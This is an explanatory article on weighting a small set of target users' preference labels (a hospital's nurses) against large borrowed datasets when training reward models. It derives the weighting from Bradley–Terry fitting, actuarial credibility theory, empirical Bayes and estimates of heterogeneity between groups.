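# How much weight a reward model should give scarce direct feedback versus borrowed preference data

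## Direct and borrowed feedback in reward models

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of another AI system, giving higher scores to those people prefer. Developers of large language models use it in place of human judges, who could not read every answer a model produces in training. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, describe its main uses as selecting training examples, supplying the reward in reinforcement learning, and ranking candidate answers once a system is in use.

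A reward model learns from recorded judgements, or labels, most of which usually come from people other than those it has to serve. A hospital that wants an assistant for its nurses might have a few dozen judgements from nurses and many thousands from other people. In this example, the nurses and their task are the target, and the nurses' judgements are direct feedback. Judgements from other people, on other tasks, or from AI judges are borrowed data. The number of direct labels is n, and the number of borrowed labels is N.

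### How comparisons become scores

Most preference labels come from pairwise comparisons, in which a judge sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. People find this much easier than writing a good answer, and Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives this as one reason for the approach's success. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale without one, but developers commonly reduce the rating to a simple choice before training. The chosen answer may still be incorrect, because the judge only compares it with the other answer.

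To turn choices into scores, developers usually rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley–Terry model each answer has a reward r, and the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change the probability, so a reward has meaning only relative to other rewards.

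Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on the subject, derives the loss (the penalty that training reduces) for a single comparison:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model scores one answer 1.2 and the other 0.4, the difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a judge picks the first answer is 0.69. The loss is 0.37 if the judge picks that answer. If the judge picks the other one, the loss is 1.17, and training pushes the two scores towards each other, and past each other if enough similar choices follow. In practice, the scores come from a language model with one extra layer on top, which outputs a single number for each answer.

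Suppose a reward model has only one adjustable number, d, a bonus for the longer of two answers, and judges pick the longer answer in 60 of 100 comparisons. The loss is lowest when σ(d), the model's predicted probability that the longer answer is preferred, is 0.60, which makes d about 0.41. The fitted model therefore reproduces the rate in the data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove a general version of this result. Minimising the Bradley–Terry loss brings the model's probabilities as close as possible to the preference rates in the training set, with each pair weighted by how often it appears there. If some set of rewards can express those rates exactly, the best fit matches them exactly. The loss does not depend on whose preferences produced the rates.

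### Why direct feedback is scarce

Direct feedback takes particular people's time, and even when anyone will do, human time is expensive compared with computation. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate from the reported labour costs of an earlier data collection that one crowdworker comparison costs $1.30 to $1.55. A pair of answers written by one AI model and labelled by another costs about one cent. At $1.30 each, $100 buys 76 crowdworker comparisons.

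Feedback from professionals costs more. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,530 pairwise judgements and 1,539 scores against marking schemes from practising lawyers. They value the lawyers' time at about $48,500, or roughly $16 an item, though much of the work was pro bono, so nobody paid that sum. Comparisons also take time, even when volunteers make them. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports an average of 419 seconds for a simple choice between two long answers to a deliberately hard question. At that pace, 40 comparisons take a little over four and a half hours.

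Preference labels also go out of date. Lambert describes a working assumption in the field that the most useful comparisons are between answers from the current family of models, because models differ in how they write. If that is right, a hospital's own labels from two model generations ago are to some extent borrowed data.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released a large set of human preferences in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, with 40,476 comparisons, each judged by three to five people from a pool of more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. They could reach that size because they recruited by general qualifications, such as a science degree or fluency in a language. A hospital that wants to know what its own nurses prefer has a much smaller pool to draw on.

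### What there is to borrow

The closest substitute for the nurses' judgements would be other health workers' judgements of similar answers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 26,804 pairwise choices from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. At least 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries took part, and the material covers 76 medical specialties. A hospital could reasonably start with this data, though a neurologist abroad and a nurse on a local ward may want different things from an answer. Preference data from the general public is a less close substitute. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for collecting votes on French-language answers, warns that some users may vote on length, tone or formatting without reading both replies carefully.

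Developers also borrow preference data across tasks. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), for instance, supplies human preferences on long-form question answering. Whether such preferences carry over to another task depends on the criteria the annotators used. Wang and colleagues asked annotators of programming examples to check that the code had enough comments to be readable, a criterion with no obvious counterpart in nursing.

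The cheapest labels come from AI judges, language models that read two answers and name the better one. Developers can reduce the noise in these labels almost as much as they like by asking the judge again. Banerjee and colleagues had their judge vote 32 times on each pair, with the answers in random order, and kept the majority verdict. On the helpfulness task, an average of 91.9% of the votes agreed with the majority. But repeated voting doesn't bring the verdict any closer to a nurse's, because any bias the judge has affects all 32 votes. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is high in noise and low in bias, and AI preference data is the reverse. This seems fair as a rough guide, but human data can only be "low in bias" relative to the people who gave the labels, and they may not be the people whose preferences matter.

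Answer length shows why the proviso is needed. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) find that the 227 human annotators in a public dataset favour longer answers, and that a language model trained on their choices in the standard way learns to write longer answers. Elhassan and colleagues also find that the answers clinicians preferred were systematically longer. A reward model trained on such data will favour long answers even for users who don't want them.

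### Forty comparisons from nurses

Suppose a hospital's nurses have compared a longer and a shorter answer 40 times and chosen the longer one 16 times, a rate of 0.40. In borrowed data from many other groups, the average rate is 0.60. The numbers are invented, but the situation is common. The goal is to estimate the nurses' true rate, meaning the share of such pairs in which they would choose the longer answer if they could judge an unlimited number. A real reward model has to estimate many such tendencies at once, and length is used here because it is easy to follow.

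The quantity being estimated here is what the nurses prefer, which may differ from what is good for patients. Elhassan and colleagues compared clinicians' choices with the same clinicians' safety ratings, and in 46.0% of the comparisons the preferred answer scored no higher on harmlessness than the rejected one. Even a perfect estimate of the nurses' preferences would not solve this problem.

The simplest approach is to pool the two sets and train on everything. If the borrowed set has 4,000 labels, of which 2,400 favour the longer answer, the pooled rate is (16 + 2,400) / 4,040, or 0.598. The Bradley–Terry fit reproduces the rate in its data, and the reward model has no marker for who judged which pair. It will therefore predict that the nurses choose the longer answer about 60% of the time, as it would if trained on the borrowed labels alone.

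The same result comes from a weighted average that gives direct feedback a weight of 40 / 4,040, just under 1%, and borrowed data the rest. These weights come from the number of comparisons in each set, not from anyone's decision. If the hospital switched to a borrowed set as large as HelpSteer3-Preference, the weight of the nurses' feedback would fall to 0.1%, even though their work had not changed. To reach a weight of one half through numbers alone, the nurses would have to make 4,000 comparisons, which would take about 465 hours at 419 seconds each.

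The low price of AI labels makes the imbalance worse. Banerjee and colleagues calculate that if a human label costs about 130 times as much as an AI label, a developer who spends 90% of a budget on human labels and 10% on AI labels still ends up with 14 AI-labelled pairs for every human one. They also trained language models directly on several such mixtures, without a separate reward model. In nearly every case the mixture did worse than the better of the two sources alone, and they suggest that mixing may dilute the better source. This evidence bears only indirectly on the hospital's problem, because an AI judge scored the results and the human labels came from no particular target group, but it gives little reason to expect that simply pooling the data will work well.

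Still, pooling by count would be right if the nurses and everyone else had the same true rate, because each label would then be equally informative about it. But pooling assumes the rates are equal without any test of whether they are. The assumption looks poor here, because if the nurses' true rate were 0.60, a sample of 40 would contain 16 or fewer choices of the longer answer less than one time in a hundred.

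### Bias, variance and the error to minimise

Whether the hospital should ignore the borrowed data and use 0.40 as its estimate depends on how large the error in each estimate is likely to be. That error can come from variance or bias.

Variance measures how much an estimate would jump about if the same people supplied a fresh batch of labels. For a single yes-or-no label with true rate p, the variance is p(1 − p), and for the average of n independent labels it is p(1 − p)/n. If the nurses' true rate is 0.40, an average over 40 labels has a variance of 0.24/40 = 0.006. Its square root, 0.077, is the typical size of the error, so a second batch of 40 could easily come out at 0.33 or 0.47. The borrowed average has a variance of only 0.24/4,000 = 0.00006. (This treats the borrowed labels as independent. Labels from the same group tend to resemble one another, so the real figure would be somewhat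 higher.)

Bias is the difference between the value an estimate would settle on, given unlimited data of the same kind, and the true value for the target. The nurses' own average is an unbiased estimate of their true rate, provided that the 40 comparisons are a fair sample of their work. The borrowed average has a bias b equal to 0.60 minus the nurses' true rate. If that rate is 0.40, b is 0.20, and another million borrowed labels would not change it. Ferrara and colleagues likewise note that biases shared by annotators do not average out.

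Mean squared error, the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth, puts variance and bias on one scale because it equals the variance plus the square of the bias. The error is the difference between the estimate and its own long-run average, plus the difference between that average and the truth. When this sum is squared and averaged, the cross-term vanishes because the first difference is zero on average. If the true rate is 0.40, the nurses' average has a mean squared error of 0.006 and the borrowed average has one of 0.04006, nearly seven times as large. If the true rate is 0.58, the nurses' average still has an error of about 0.006, but the borrowed average has one of less than 0.0005.

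The hospital can also take something from each. Let Z be the weight on direct feedback, so that the estimate is Z × 0.40 + (1 − Z) × 0.60. Since the two sets of labels are independent, its mean squared error is

Z² × (variance of the direct average) + (1 − Z)² × (variance of the borrowed average + b²)

Raising Z makes the estimate noisier because the sample is small, and lowering it adds more bias from other people's data. The table gives the error for three possible true rates and three weights.

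| Nurses' true rate | Pooling by count (Z ≈ 0.01) | Equal weight (Z = 0.5) | Direct feedback only (Z = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.0393 | 0.0115 | 0.0060 |
| 0.50 | 0.0099 | 0.0041 | 0.0063 |
| 0.58 | 0.0005 | 0.0016 | 0.0061 |

Pooling by count is very accurate if the nurses are nearly typical and very inaccurate if they are not, while direct feedback alone has about the same moderate error either way. The hospital wants the Z that gives the smallest mean squared error for the target, but it cannot look this up in a table like this one, because finding the right row requires knowing the rate it is trying to estimate. It can use the borrowed data to estimate how far groups usually are from the average. Credibility theory, a branch of insurance mathematics, converts that spread into a weight of the form n/(n + k).

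## The credibility weight and where it comes from

Insurers faced the hospital's problem decades before reward models existed. When a client has a short claims record, the insurer must decide how much weight to give it against the records of many other clients when setting the premium. *Chapter 18 Credibility and Bonus-Malus*, from an actuarial textbook, gives the example of a small employer that wants dental cover for its male staff aged 18 to 25. Over three years it had 8, 12 and 10 such employees, with average costs of $500, $400 and $900, or $593 per employee per year overall. The insurer's standard rate, based on far more data, is $700. The client's lower average may be luck, but it is the only evidence about this particular client, and charging $700 would ignore it.

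American actuaries answered with a weighted average, and one of their early methods based the weight on a chosen level of precision. OpenActTexts' *Chapter 9 Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, from an open textbook, explains the method. The actuary decides how close a client's average should come to the truth, and how often, then calculates the number of observations needed, n₀. The client's average gets full weight if it is based on at least n₀ observations. If it is based on a smaller number, n, its weight is √(n/n₀).

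If the hospital wanted to be within five percentage points of the nurses' true rate 90% of the time, n₀ would be about 260, and 40 comparisons would get a weight of 0.39, giving an estimate of 0.52. With a tolerance of ten points, n₀ would be about 65, the weight 0.78 and the estimate 0.44. The tolerance therefore determines which answer the nurses seem to prefer. The rule doesn't account for how much groups differ from one another, which should determine how useful other people's data is.

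### Deriving the weight

In *Experience Rating and Credibility*, a report to a meeting of actuaries that was published in 1967, Bühlmann (1965) derived a weight that does depend on those differences. American actuaries already used a formula of the same form, and he noted that it worked well, but nobody had justified it in general. His main step was to treat each client's true average as a random draw from a population of clients.

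For the hospital, the population is the groups of people who judge AI answers. Each group has a true rate of choosing the longer answer, and these rates have mean μ and variance τ², called the heterogeneity. The nurses' true rate is θ, and the rate observed in their n labels is x̄. For a given θ, x̄ has mean θ. Label noise gives it a variance of σ²/n, where σ² is the noise variance of one label, averaged over groups.

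Bühlmann looked for the best estimate of the form a + Zx̄, meaning the one with the least mean squared error over all the groups and labels that might have come up. The error splits into two parts:

a + Zx̄ − θ = Z(x̄ − θ) + [a − (1 − Z)θ]

The first part is label noise, which averages zero whatever θ is, so the cross-term vanishes as before. The noise contributes Z²σ²/n. The second part is smallest in mean square when a equals the average of (1 − Z)θ, which is (1 − Z)μ, and then it contributes (1 − Z)²τ². The estimate is therefore Zx̄ + (1 − Z)μ, and

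mean squared error = Z²σ²/n + (1 − Z)²τ²

This is the trade-off between noise and bias from the hospital's earlier calculation, with one change. The squared bias b², which the hospital could not know, has given way to its average over groups, τ². (The formula also takes μ as known exactly, which is reasonable if the borrowed data comes from many groups.) Setting the derivative with respect to Z to zero gives Zσ²/n = (1 − Z)τ², and so

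Z = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n) = n / (n + k), where k = σ²/τ²

The credibility constant k is measured in labels. When n equals k, the noise in the nurses' average is as large as the typical difference between groups, and the two sources get equal weight. The formula for the weight does not include N, the number of borrowed labels. More borrowed labels would help the hospital estimate μ, σ² and τ², but, unlike under pooling, they would not by themselves reduce the weight of the nurses' labels.

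The derivation uses only means and variances, so the result holds for any distribution with a finite variance, as Morris (2026) points out in *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay*. Giving each label its own coefficient, as *Credibility Clustering for Experience Rating* (2026) does in setting up the problem, doesn't help if labels from the same group are equally noisy and independent, because the best coefficients are then equal.

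### The nurses' weight

Suppose τ² is 0.01. The standard deviation between groups is then 0.10, so most groups' true rates lie between about 0.40 and 0.80. A label from a group with true rate p has variance p(1 − p), and the average of this over groups is μ(1 − μ) − τ², or 0.24 − 0.01 = 0.23. So k is 0.23/0.01 = 23, and with 40 comparisons

Z = 40 / (40 + 23) = 0.63

estimate = 0.63 × 0.40 + 0.37 × 0.60 = 0.47

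The combined estimate has a mean squared error of 0.0037, averaged over groups like these, compared with 0.0058 for the direct labels alone and 0.01 for the borrowed average alone. In the Bradley–Terry model, the bonus for the longer answer is 0.41 on the borrowed data, −0.41 on the nurses' labels, and −0.11 with the combined estimate, so the reward model should lean slightly towards shorter answers.

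With fewer comparisons, the reward model would predict that the nurses prefer the longer answer. If they had made only 10 comparisons and chosen the longer answer in 4, their observed rate would still be 0.40, but Z would be 10/33 = 0.30 and the estimate 0.54. That prediction could still be right, since a group with a true rate of 0.60 would choose the longer answer four times or fewer in about one in six batches of ten. At an observed rate of 0.40, the prediction switches to the shorter answer above 23 comparisons, the point where Z is 0.50 and the estimate is midway between 0.40 and 0.60.

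### Groups with unequal amounts of data

In 1970 Bühlmann and Erwin Straub extended the model to clients whose exposure to risk varies. OpenActTexts illustrates this with a business that insures 9 vehicles in one year, 12 in the next and 15 in the third. A year with 15 vehicles gives a more reliable average than a year with 9, because the variance of a year's average is σ² divided by the number of vehicles. The Bühlmann–Straub model weights each year by its number of vehicles, and the total, 36, replaces n. The fleet had 13 claims, or 0.36 per vehicle per year. The population average is 0.50 and k is 10, so Z is 36/46 = 0.78 and the estimate is 0.39.

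Each client has its own weight, Z, but k is the same for all clients. With k at 23, a client that has supplied 10 labels gets a weight of 0.30, one with 40 gets 0.63, and one with 400 gets 0.95.

When groups differ in size, OpenActTexts calculates μ by weighting each group's average by its Z. A group with 4,000 labels then counts about 3.3 times as much as a group with 10. In an average over all labels, it would count 400 times as much, and μ would mostly reflect the groups with the most labels. Weighting by Z also makes the final estimates add up to the overall total.

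### The same answer from a prior distribution

A Bayesian would start from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each true rate is before the nurses' labels come in, and update it with Bayes's theorem. For a rate between 0 and 1 the convenient choice is a beta distribution. It has two parameters, α and β, and its mean is α/(α + β). After x choices of the longer answer in n comparisons, the updated distribution is again a beta, with parameters α + x and β + n − x. Its mean is

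(α + x) / (α + β + n)

The prior has the same effect on the estimate as α + β earlier comparisons, α of them won by the longer answer. A Beta(13.8, 9.2) prior has a mean of 13.8/23 = 0.60 and a variance of 0.24/24 = 0.01, the same as μ and τ² in the nurses' example. The updated mean matches the credibility estimate in both cases: 29.8/63 = 0.47 when the longer answer wins 16 of 40 comparisons, and 17.8/33 = 0.54 when it wins 4 of 10.

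The match holds for every beta prior. The variance of a beta distribution is μ(1 − μ)/(α + β + 1), and putting this into σ²/τ² gives k = α + β. Actuaries call such cases exact credibility. OpenActTexts lists several others, including normal data with a normal prior.

The Bayesian calculation also gives a full distribution for the nurses' true rate. After 40 comparisons, its standard deviation is 0.06, and there is still about a one-in-three chance that the rate is above one half. So although the estimate has moved from 0.60 to 0.47, the hospital should not be confident that its nurses prefer shorter answers.

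### Empirical Bayes and Stein's theorem

Statisticians arrived at similar estimates at about the same time, starting from a different question. In *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics*, Robbins (1956) considered an estimation problem that recurs many times, with each true value drawn from the same unknown prior. He showed that the accumulated observations can take the place of the prior, which a Bayesian would otherwise have to know, and called the approach empirical Bayes.

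Robbins's simplest example concerns counts of random events, such as insurance claims, that follow a Poisson distribution. For someone with x events, the estimate of the true average is (x + 1) times the number of people with x + 1 events, divided by the number with x. OpenActTexts has an exercise with 2,000 policyholders, of whom 923 made no claim in five years and 682 made one. Robbins's rule gives an expected 682/923 = 0.74 claims per five years for those who made none. For yes-or-no data such as preference labels, the same approach does about as well as knowing the prior but having one fewer label per group, which is a small loss when each group has 40 labels.

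The result that surprised statisticians came from James and Stein (1961), in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*. Suppose there are m unknown true values, and each yields one measurement with normally distributed noise of variance 1. The obvious estimate of each true value is its own measurement, which gives an expected total squared error of m. James and Stein multiplied every measurement by the same factor,

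1 − (m − 2)/S, where S is the sum of the squared measurements

They proved that if m is at least 3, the expected total squared error is m minus (m − 2)² times the expected value of 1/S. This is below m whatever the true values are, and it equals 2 if they are all zero. With one or two targets, no method beats the plain measurements for every set of true values.

Shrinkage helps because noise spreads measurements out. The expected sum of the squared measurements is the sum of the squared true values plus m, so on average the measurements lie too far from zero. The theorem holds even when the targets are unrelated, but if they are very different, S is large, the factor is close to 1, and shrinkage helps little.

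James and Stein's factor is in effect an estimated credibility weight. A later textbook chapter, *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, makes the connection by supposing that the true values come from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ². The best factor is then τ²/(τ² + 1), which is Z for a noise variance of 1. Since (m − 2)/S averages 1/(τ² + 1), James and Stein's factor estimates Z from the measurements. With ten targets and a τ² of 1, estimating Z makes the total error 20% higher than if τ² were known.

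Zero is seldom a sensible value to shrink towards. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, shrank towards the average of all the measurements instead, which changes m − 2 to m − 3 and requires at least four targets. They tested this on 18 baseball players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season, predicting each player's batting average (the share of attempts that produce a hit) for the rest of the season.

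The weight estimated from the data for each player's own record was only 0.21, equivalent to a k of about 170 attempts. On the scale Efron and Morris used, the total squared error was 17.56 for the players' own averages and 5.01 for the shrunken estimates, which were closer to the truth for 15 of the 18 players. One exception was Roberto Clemente, whom they had included as an unusually good hitter. He started at .400 and batted .346 over the rest of the season, but the method predicted .290.

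Efron and Morris also handled unequal amounts of data, using rates of toxoplasmosis, an infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The highest measured rate was 29% above expectation with a standard error of 30 percentage points, and the estimate for that city shrank to 3.5% above. The next-highest rate was 21% above expectation with a standard error of 4 points, and its estimate shrank only to 19%. As in the Bühlmann–Straub model, the noisier average shrank more.

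Stein's theorem guarantees that shrinking lowers the expected total error over three or more targets, but the error for an unusual target such as Clemente can increase. The theorem therefore gives a hospital that cares only about its own nurses little reason to shrink. Bühlmann's argument does apply to a single target, but it minimises the average error over the groups that target might have been. That is a good reason to shrink only if the hospital has no grounds for thinking that its nurses differ from those groups.

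### Exchangeability

Statisticians call this condition exchangeability. Before seeing the nurses' labels, the hospital must have no reason to expect their true rate to be higher or lower than any other group's. Shuffling the groups' names would not change its expectations.

The assumption fails if the hospital already knows, for instance, that clinical staff tend to prefer short answers. Suppose that groups of clinical staff average 0.45. The estimate of 0.47 has then been shrunk towards the wrong value, 0.60, and for nurses it will be too high by (1 − Z) × 0.15, or 0.055, on average. Replacing 0.60 with 0.45 and keeping the same k gives 0.42. The borrowed average can also be a prediction based on what is known about each group. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* uses this approach for the kidney function of 157 volunteers. Kidney function declines with age, so the paper shrinks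 each person's score towards the value typical of their age.

Groups with little data may differ systematically from groups with a lot. According to *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (2022), the standard method gives every unit the same prior, however precise its estimate. Morris found that this does harm in the loss records of 96 American commercial motor insurers. Small and medium-sized companies tended to have lower losses relative to premiums than the overall average, which mostly reflected large companies. Shrinking fully to that average would have overstated the two groups' mean losses by about 6% and 26%. Preference data could have the same problem if the people who supply the most labels have unusual tastes.

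Another remedy is to borrow more from similar groups. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, objects that standard credibility treats a mile in Phoenix and a mile in Miami alike, despite their different streets and weather. Jang's model, fitted to 648 crashes of Waymo's driverless cars in four metropolitan areas, learns how similar the cities are and sets how much each borrows from the others accordingly. Partial pooling clearly beat treating each city separately, but four cities were too few to show that the similarity measure helped, and Jang calculates that it would take about twelve. *In-Context Learning Enhanced Credibility Transformer* (Padayachy, Richman and colleagues, 2025) uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, that also weights borrowed cases by their similarity and by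 the amount of data behind them. It improved predictions on French motor-insurance data, where there are far more cases to learn from.

If the hospital suspects that its nurses are unusual but can't say how, it can limit how far the estimate moves from their own average. Efron and Morris calculated that with no limit, the expected squared error for a single baseball player could reach 4.6 times that of his plain average. A limit of about two-thirds of a standard error reduced this maximum to 1.52 times and kept 80% of the overall reduction in error. The nurses' estimate moves by 0.073, which is less than the standard error of 0.076, so a limit of one standard error wouldn't change it.

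### A linear estimate

Bühlmann's estimate is the best straight-line function of the observed rate, but a curved function may be better. Suppose half the groups have a true rate of 0.50 and the other half 0.70. The mean is still 0.60, τ² 0.01 and k 23, so the credibility estimate for the nurses is still 0.47, even though no group has that true rate. Sixteen choices in 40 are about 970 times as probable at a rate of 0.50 as at 0.70, so a full Bayesian calculation gives 0.50.

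In this case the formula is still the best linear estimate, but using it leaves some avoidable error. The error would be larger in a population where most groups are nearly identical and a few are far away, because one value of Z would shrink the distant groups too much and the others too little. Calculating the full Bayesian answer requires the whole shape of the prior, which is much harder to learn than its mean and variance. Padayachy and colleagues describe Bühlmann's formula as a way to avoid that calculation, which is often intractable.

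Linear estimates are also sensitive to extreme observations. One very large claim can dominate a client's average, and Bühlmann reports the actuary Marcel Derron's calculation of how much credibility improves when the largest claim is left out. Yes-or-no labels avoid this problem because one label can move the average of 40 labels by at most 0.025.

### Known variances

The formula treats σ² and τ² as known, and the nurses' estimate depends heavily on τ². If τ, the standard deviation between groups, were 0.05 instead of 0.10, k would be 95, Z would be 0.30 and the estimate would be 0.54. If τ were 0.20, k would be 5, Z would be 0.89 and the estimate would be 0.42. These estimates fall on opposite sides of 0.5, so an error in τ² can reverse the predicted preference, just as a smaller sample can.

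The noise term can be wrong too. Dividing σ² by n assumes that the labels are independent, but the 40 comparisons might come from four nurses who made ten each. If two labels from the same nurse have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the average is 1.9 times as large, and the 40 labels carry only as much information as 21 independent ones. Z falls to 0.48 and the estimate rises to just over 0.50. Bühlmann noted that his derivation still works without independence if the correct variance replaces σ²/n. The labelers' preferences must also be stable, because old labels are biased if the group has since changed its mind, and no variance term in the formula accounts for that bias.

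Finally, one k may not suit every group. Morris estimated k separately for small, medium-sized and large insurers, measuring exposure by premiums, and got about 577, 9,163 and 51,360, compared with 17,547 for all of them together. The common k gave a typical small company's own record a weight of 0.16, while the k for small companies would have given it 0.85. In two later years of data, differences between small companies were about four times as large as the model with the common k predicted. A model that let the weight vary with size and gave recent years more influence removed that discrepancy and cut the overall prediction error by 25%. With only 96 companies, the 90% interval for that reduction ran from 7% to 42%.

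## Estimating how much preferences differ between sources

The nurses' estimate was 0.54 when the standard deviation between groups, τ, was 0.05, and 0.42 when τ was 0.20. The hospital therefore needs a reasonable value for the heterogeneity τ², but it sees only each group's observed rate, which differs from the true rate because of label noise. This noise makes the observed rates more spread out than the true rates, so the hospital has to estimate how much of the spread is noise.

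### Subtracting the label noise

If every group has n labels, the expected variance of the observed rates is τ² + σ²/n. The method of moments estimates τ² by calculating the observed variance and subtracting an estimate of the noise variance, σ²/n. This estimate comes from the labels within each group. For a group with observed rate x̄, the quantity x̄(1 − x̄)/(n − 1) equals the noise variance on average.

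Suppose the borrowed data has 20 comparisons per group and the true heterogeneity, τ², is 0.01, as in the nurses' example. The noise variance is 0.23/20 = 0.0115, so the observed rates should have a variance of about 0.0215. Say five groups chose the longer answer 8, 11, 12, 13 and 16 times. Their rates have a variance of 0.0213, of which noise accounts for 0.0117, leaving an estimate of 0.0095 for τ². With this estimate, the nurses' 40 comparisons get a weight of 0.62, close to the 0.63 they would get with the true τ².

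This result is partly due to chance. If the last group had chosen the longer answer 14 times instead of 16, the estimate of τ² would be 0.0010 and the nurses' weight would be 0.14. If the first group had also chosen it 9 times instead of 8, the estimate of τ² would be −0.0031.

A variance can't be negative, so the usual practice is to replace a negative estimate with zero. The most common formula, published by Rebecca DerSimonian and Nan Laird in 1986 for combining medical studies, has this cut-off built in. *Extending the coefficient of variation for measuring heterogeneity following a meta-regression* (2021) describes it. In the notation used here, for m groups with unequal amounts of data, it is

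estimate of τ² = max{0, [Q − (m − 1)] / [Σw − Σw²/Σw]}

Each group's w is one divided by its noise variance, and Q is the sum over groups of w times the squared distance between the group's rate and the weighted average. If the groups' true rates are all equal, Q is about m − 1, so the numerator measures the spread beyond what noise alone would produce. When every group has the same w, the formula reduces to the simple subtraction.

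If the estimated difference between sources is zero, Z is also zero, and the hospital would ignore its own nurses' feedback. But an estimate of zero often means only that there is too little data to detect the differences. In the nurses' example, a weight of zero would raise the mean squared error from 0.0037 to 0.01. Estimates of zero are also common in practice. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) fits 18 models to people's votes on pairs of stories, and the estimated variance between pairs is zero in six of them.

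### How many groups it takes

If the m observed rates are roughly normally distributed, the standard error of their variance is the variance times √(2/(m − 1)). The table applies this formula to groups with 20 comparisons each, with the noise variance treated as known.

| Number of groups | Standard error of the observed variance | Chance that the estimate of τ² is zero | Range containing the nurses' weight 90% of the time |
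|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0152 | 29% | 0 to 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.0043 | 0.3% | 0.37 to 0.75 |
| 500 | 0.0014 | practically none | 0.58 to 0.68 |

With five groups, the standard error is larger than the heterogeneity the hospital is trying to detect, so the resulting weight is highly uncertain. More labels from the same five groups would not help much. Even with unlimited labels, the standard error would be 0.007, because five true rates are too few to estimate the spread of a whole population precisely. If the total number of labels is fixed, the standard error is smallest when each group has about k labels, so 20 per group is close to ideal here.

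The average that the nurses' estimate shrinks towards is also uncertain, with a standard error of 0.066 with five groups. *Moment-based Random-effects Meta-analysis Equipped with Huber's M-Estimation* (2024) warns that moment-based analyses often understate this kind of error.

The subtraction also goes wrong if the noise estimate is too small. If each group's 20 comparisons come from two people who made ten each, with the same correlation of 0.1 as in the earlier example of four nurses, the true noise variance is 0.022 instead of 0.0115. The difference is then counted as heterogeneity, and the estimate of τ² is about 0.02, twice the true value. *Who and What?* (2026) gives an example from POPQUORN, a public set of annotations. In an analysis that ignored which person gave each rating, Black annotators' ratings differed from the reference group's by 0.18 points, with a standard error of 0.045.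 Allowing for differences between individuals raised the standard error to 0.160, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

### Restricted maximum likelihood and Bayesian estimates

Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) assumes that true rates and noise are normally distributed and finds the τ² that makes the observed spread most probable. Ordinary maximum likelihood does the same but treats the average as known, even though it is estimated from the same data, which makes the estimate of τ² too low. For the first set of five groups above, it would divide the sum of squares by five instead of four and put τ² at 0.0053 instead of 0.0095. "Restricted" refers to the correction for this bias.

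When all groups have the same amount of data, REML and the method of moments give the same answer, unless the answer is negative. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) relies on this to analyse the scores that models from seven AI providers gave to the same texts. When groups differ in size, DerSimonian and Laird's formula weights them by label noise alone, so the largest groups dominate. REML prevents this by adding τ² to each group's noise before weighting. *Simulation study of estimating between-study variance and overall effect in meta-analyses* (2019) calls the moment formula popular "but rather biased" and considers REML superior. The choice may matter less with a lot of data. With about 1,400 raters, *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) found that the two methods differed by 3.5% for one variance and 11.1% for another.

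REML can still estimate τ as zero. A full Bayesian analysis avoids this by giving τ a prior distribution and averaging over the values that remain plausible. For the five groups whose moment estimate was negative, if the prior for τ is the positive half of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.10, the nurses' weight averages about 0.31 instead of zero. With a prior half as wide, it averages 0.19, so the prior has a large influence with only five groups, though it would hardly matter with 500.

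### When there is only one borrowed source

The hospital cannot estimate how much preferences differ between sources if all the borrowed labels come from one source (m = 1), however many labels that source provides. It also cannot estimate this from a pooled file that does not record which group gave each label, because the variance of a single label in that file is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 whether the groups are identical or very different.

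A single source with many identified annotators is enough to estimate how much those annotators differ from one another, but this is different from the gap between their average and the nurses' rate. Crowdworkers might all agree with one another and still want something different from what nurses want.

So the hospital has to assume a value for τ². It could take one from similar data that does record groups, such as other hospitals' labels, and then check how the estimate changes over a plausible range. Since τ of 0.05 and τ of 0.20 lead to opposite predictions about the nurses, it should report both results. Even with many sources, the spread between them would not show a bias that they all share.

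### Disagreement and inconsistency

Suppose 60% of people choose answer A over answer B. They may truly disagree, with 60% always choosing A and the rest always choosing B. Or everyone may be undecided and choose A with probability 0.6. Collecting one label from each person can't distinguish these two cases. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) proves that the average of m such labels has variance p(1 − p)/m in both cases, where p is the probability that a label favors A.

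Asking the same people again separates them. People with fixed views give the same answer twice, while undecided people do so with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. In general, if a person's second answer doesn't depend on remembering the first,

noise variance of one label = (1 − rate of agreement with oneself) / 2

and the rest of p(1 − p) is disagreement between people. In the method of moments, a group's 20 comparisons act as repeated measurements of its overall rate. For one person's view of one pair, there is no substitute for asking again.

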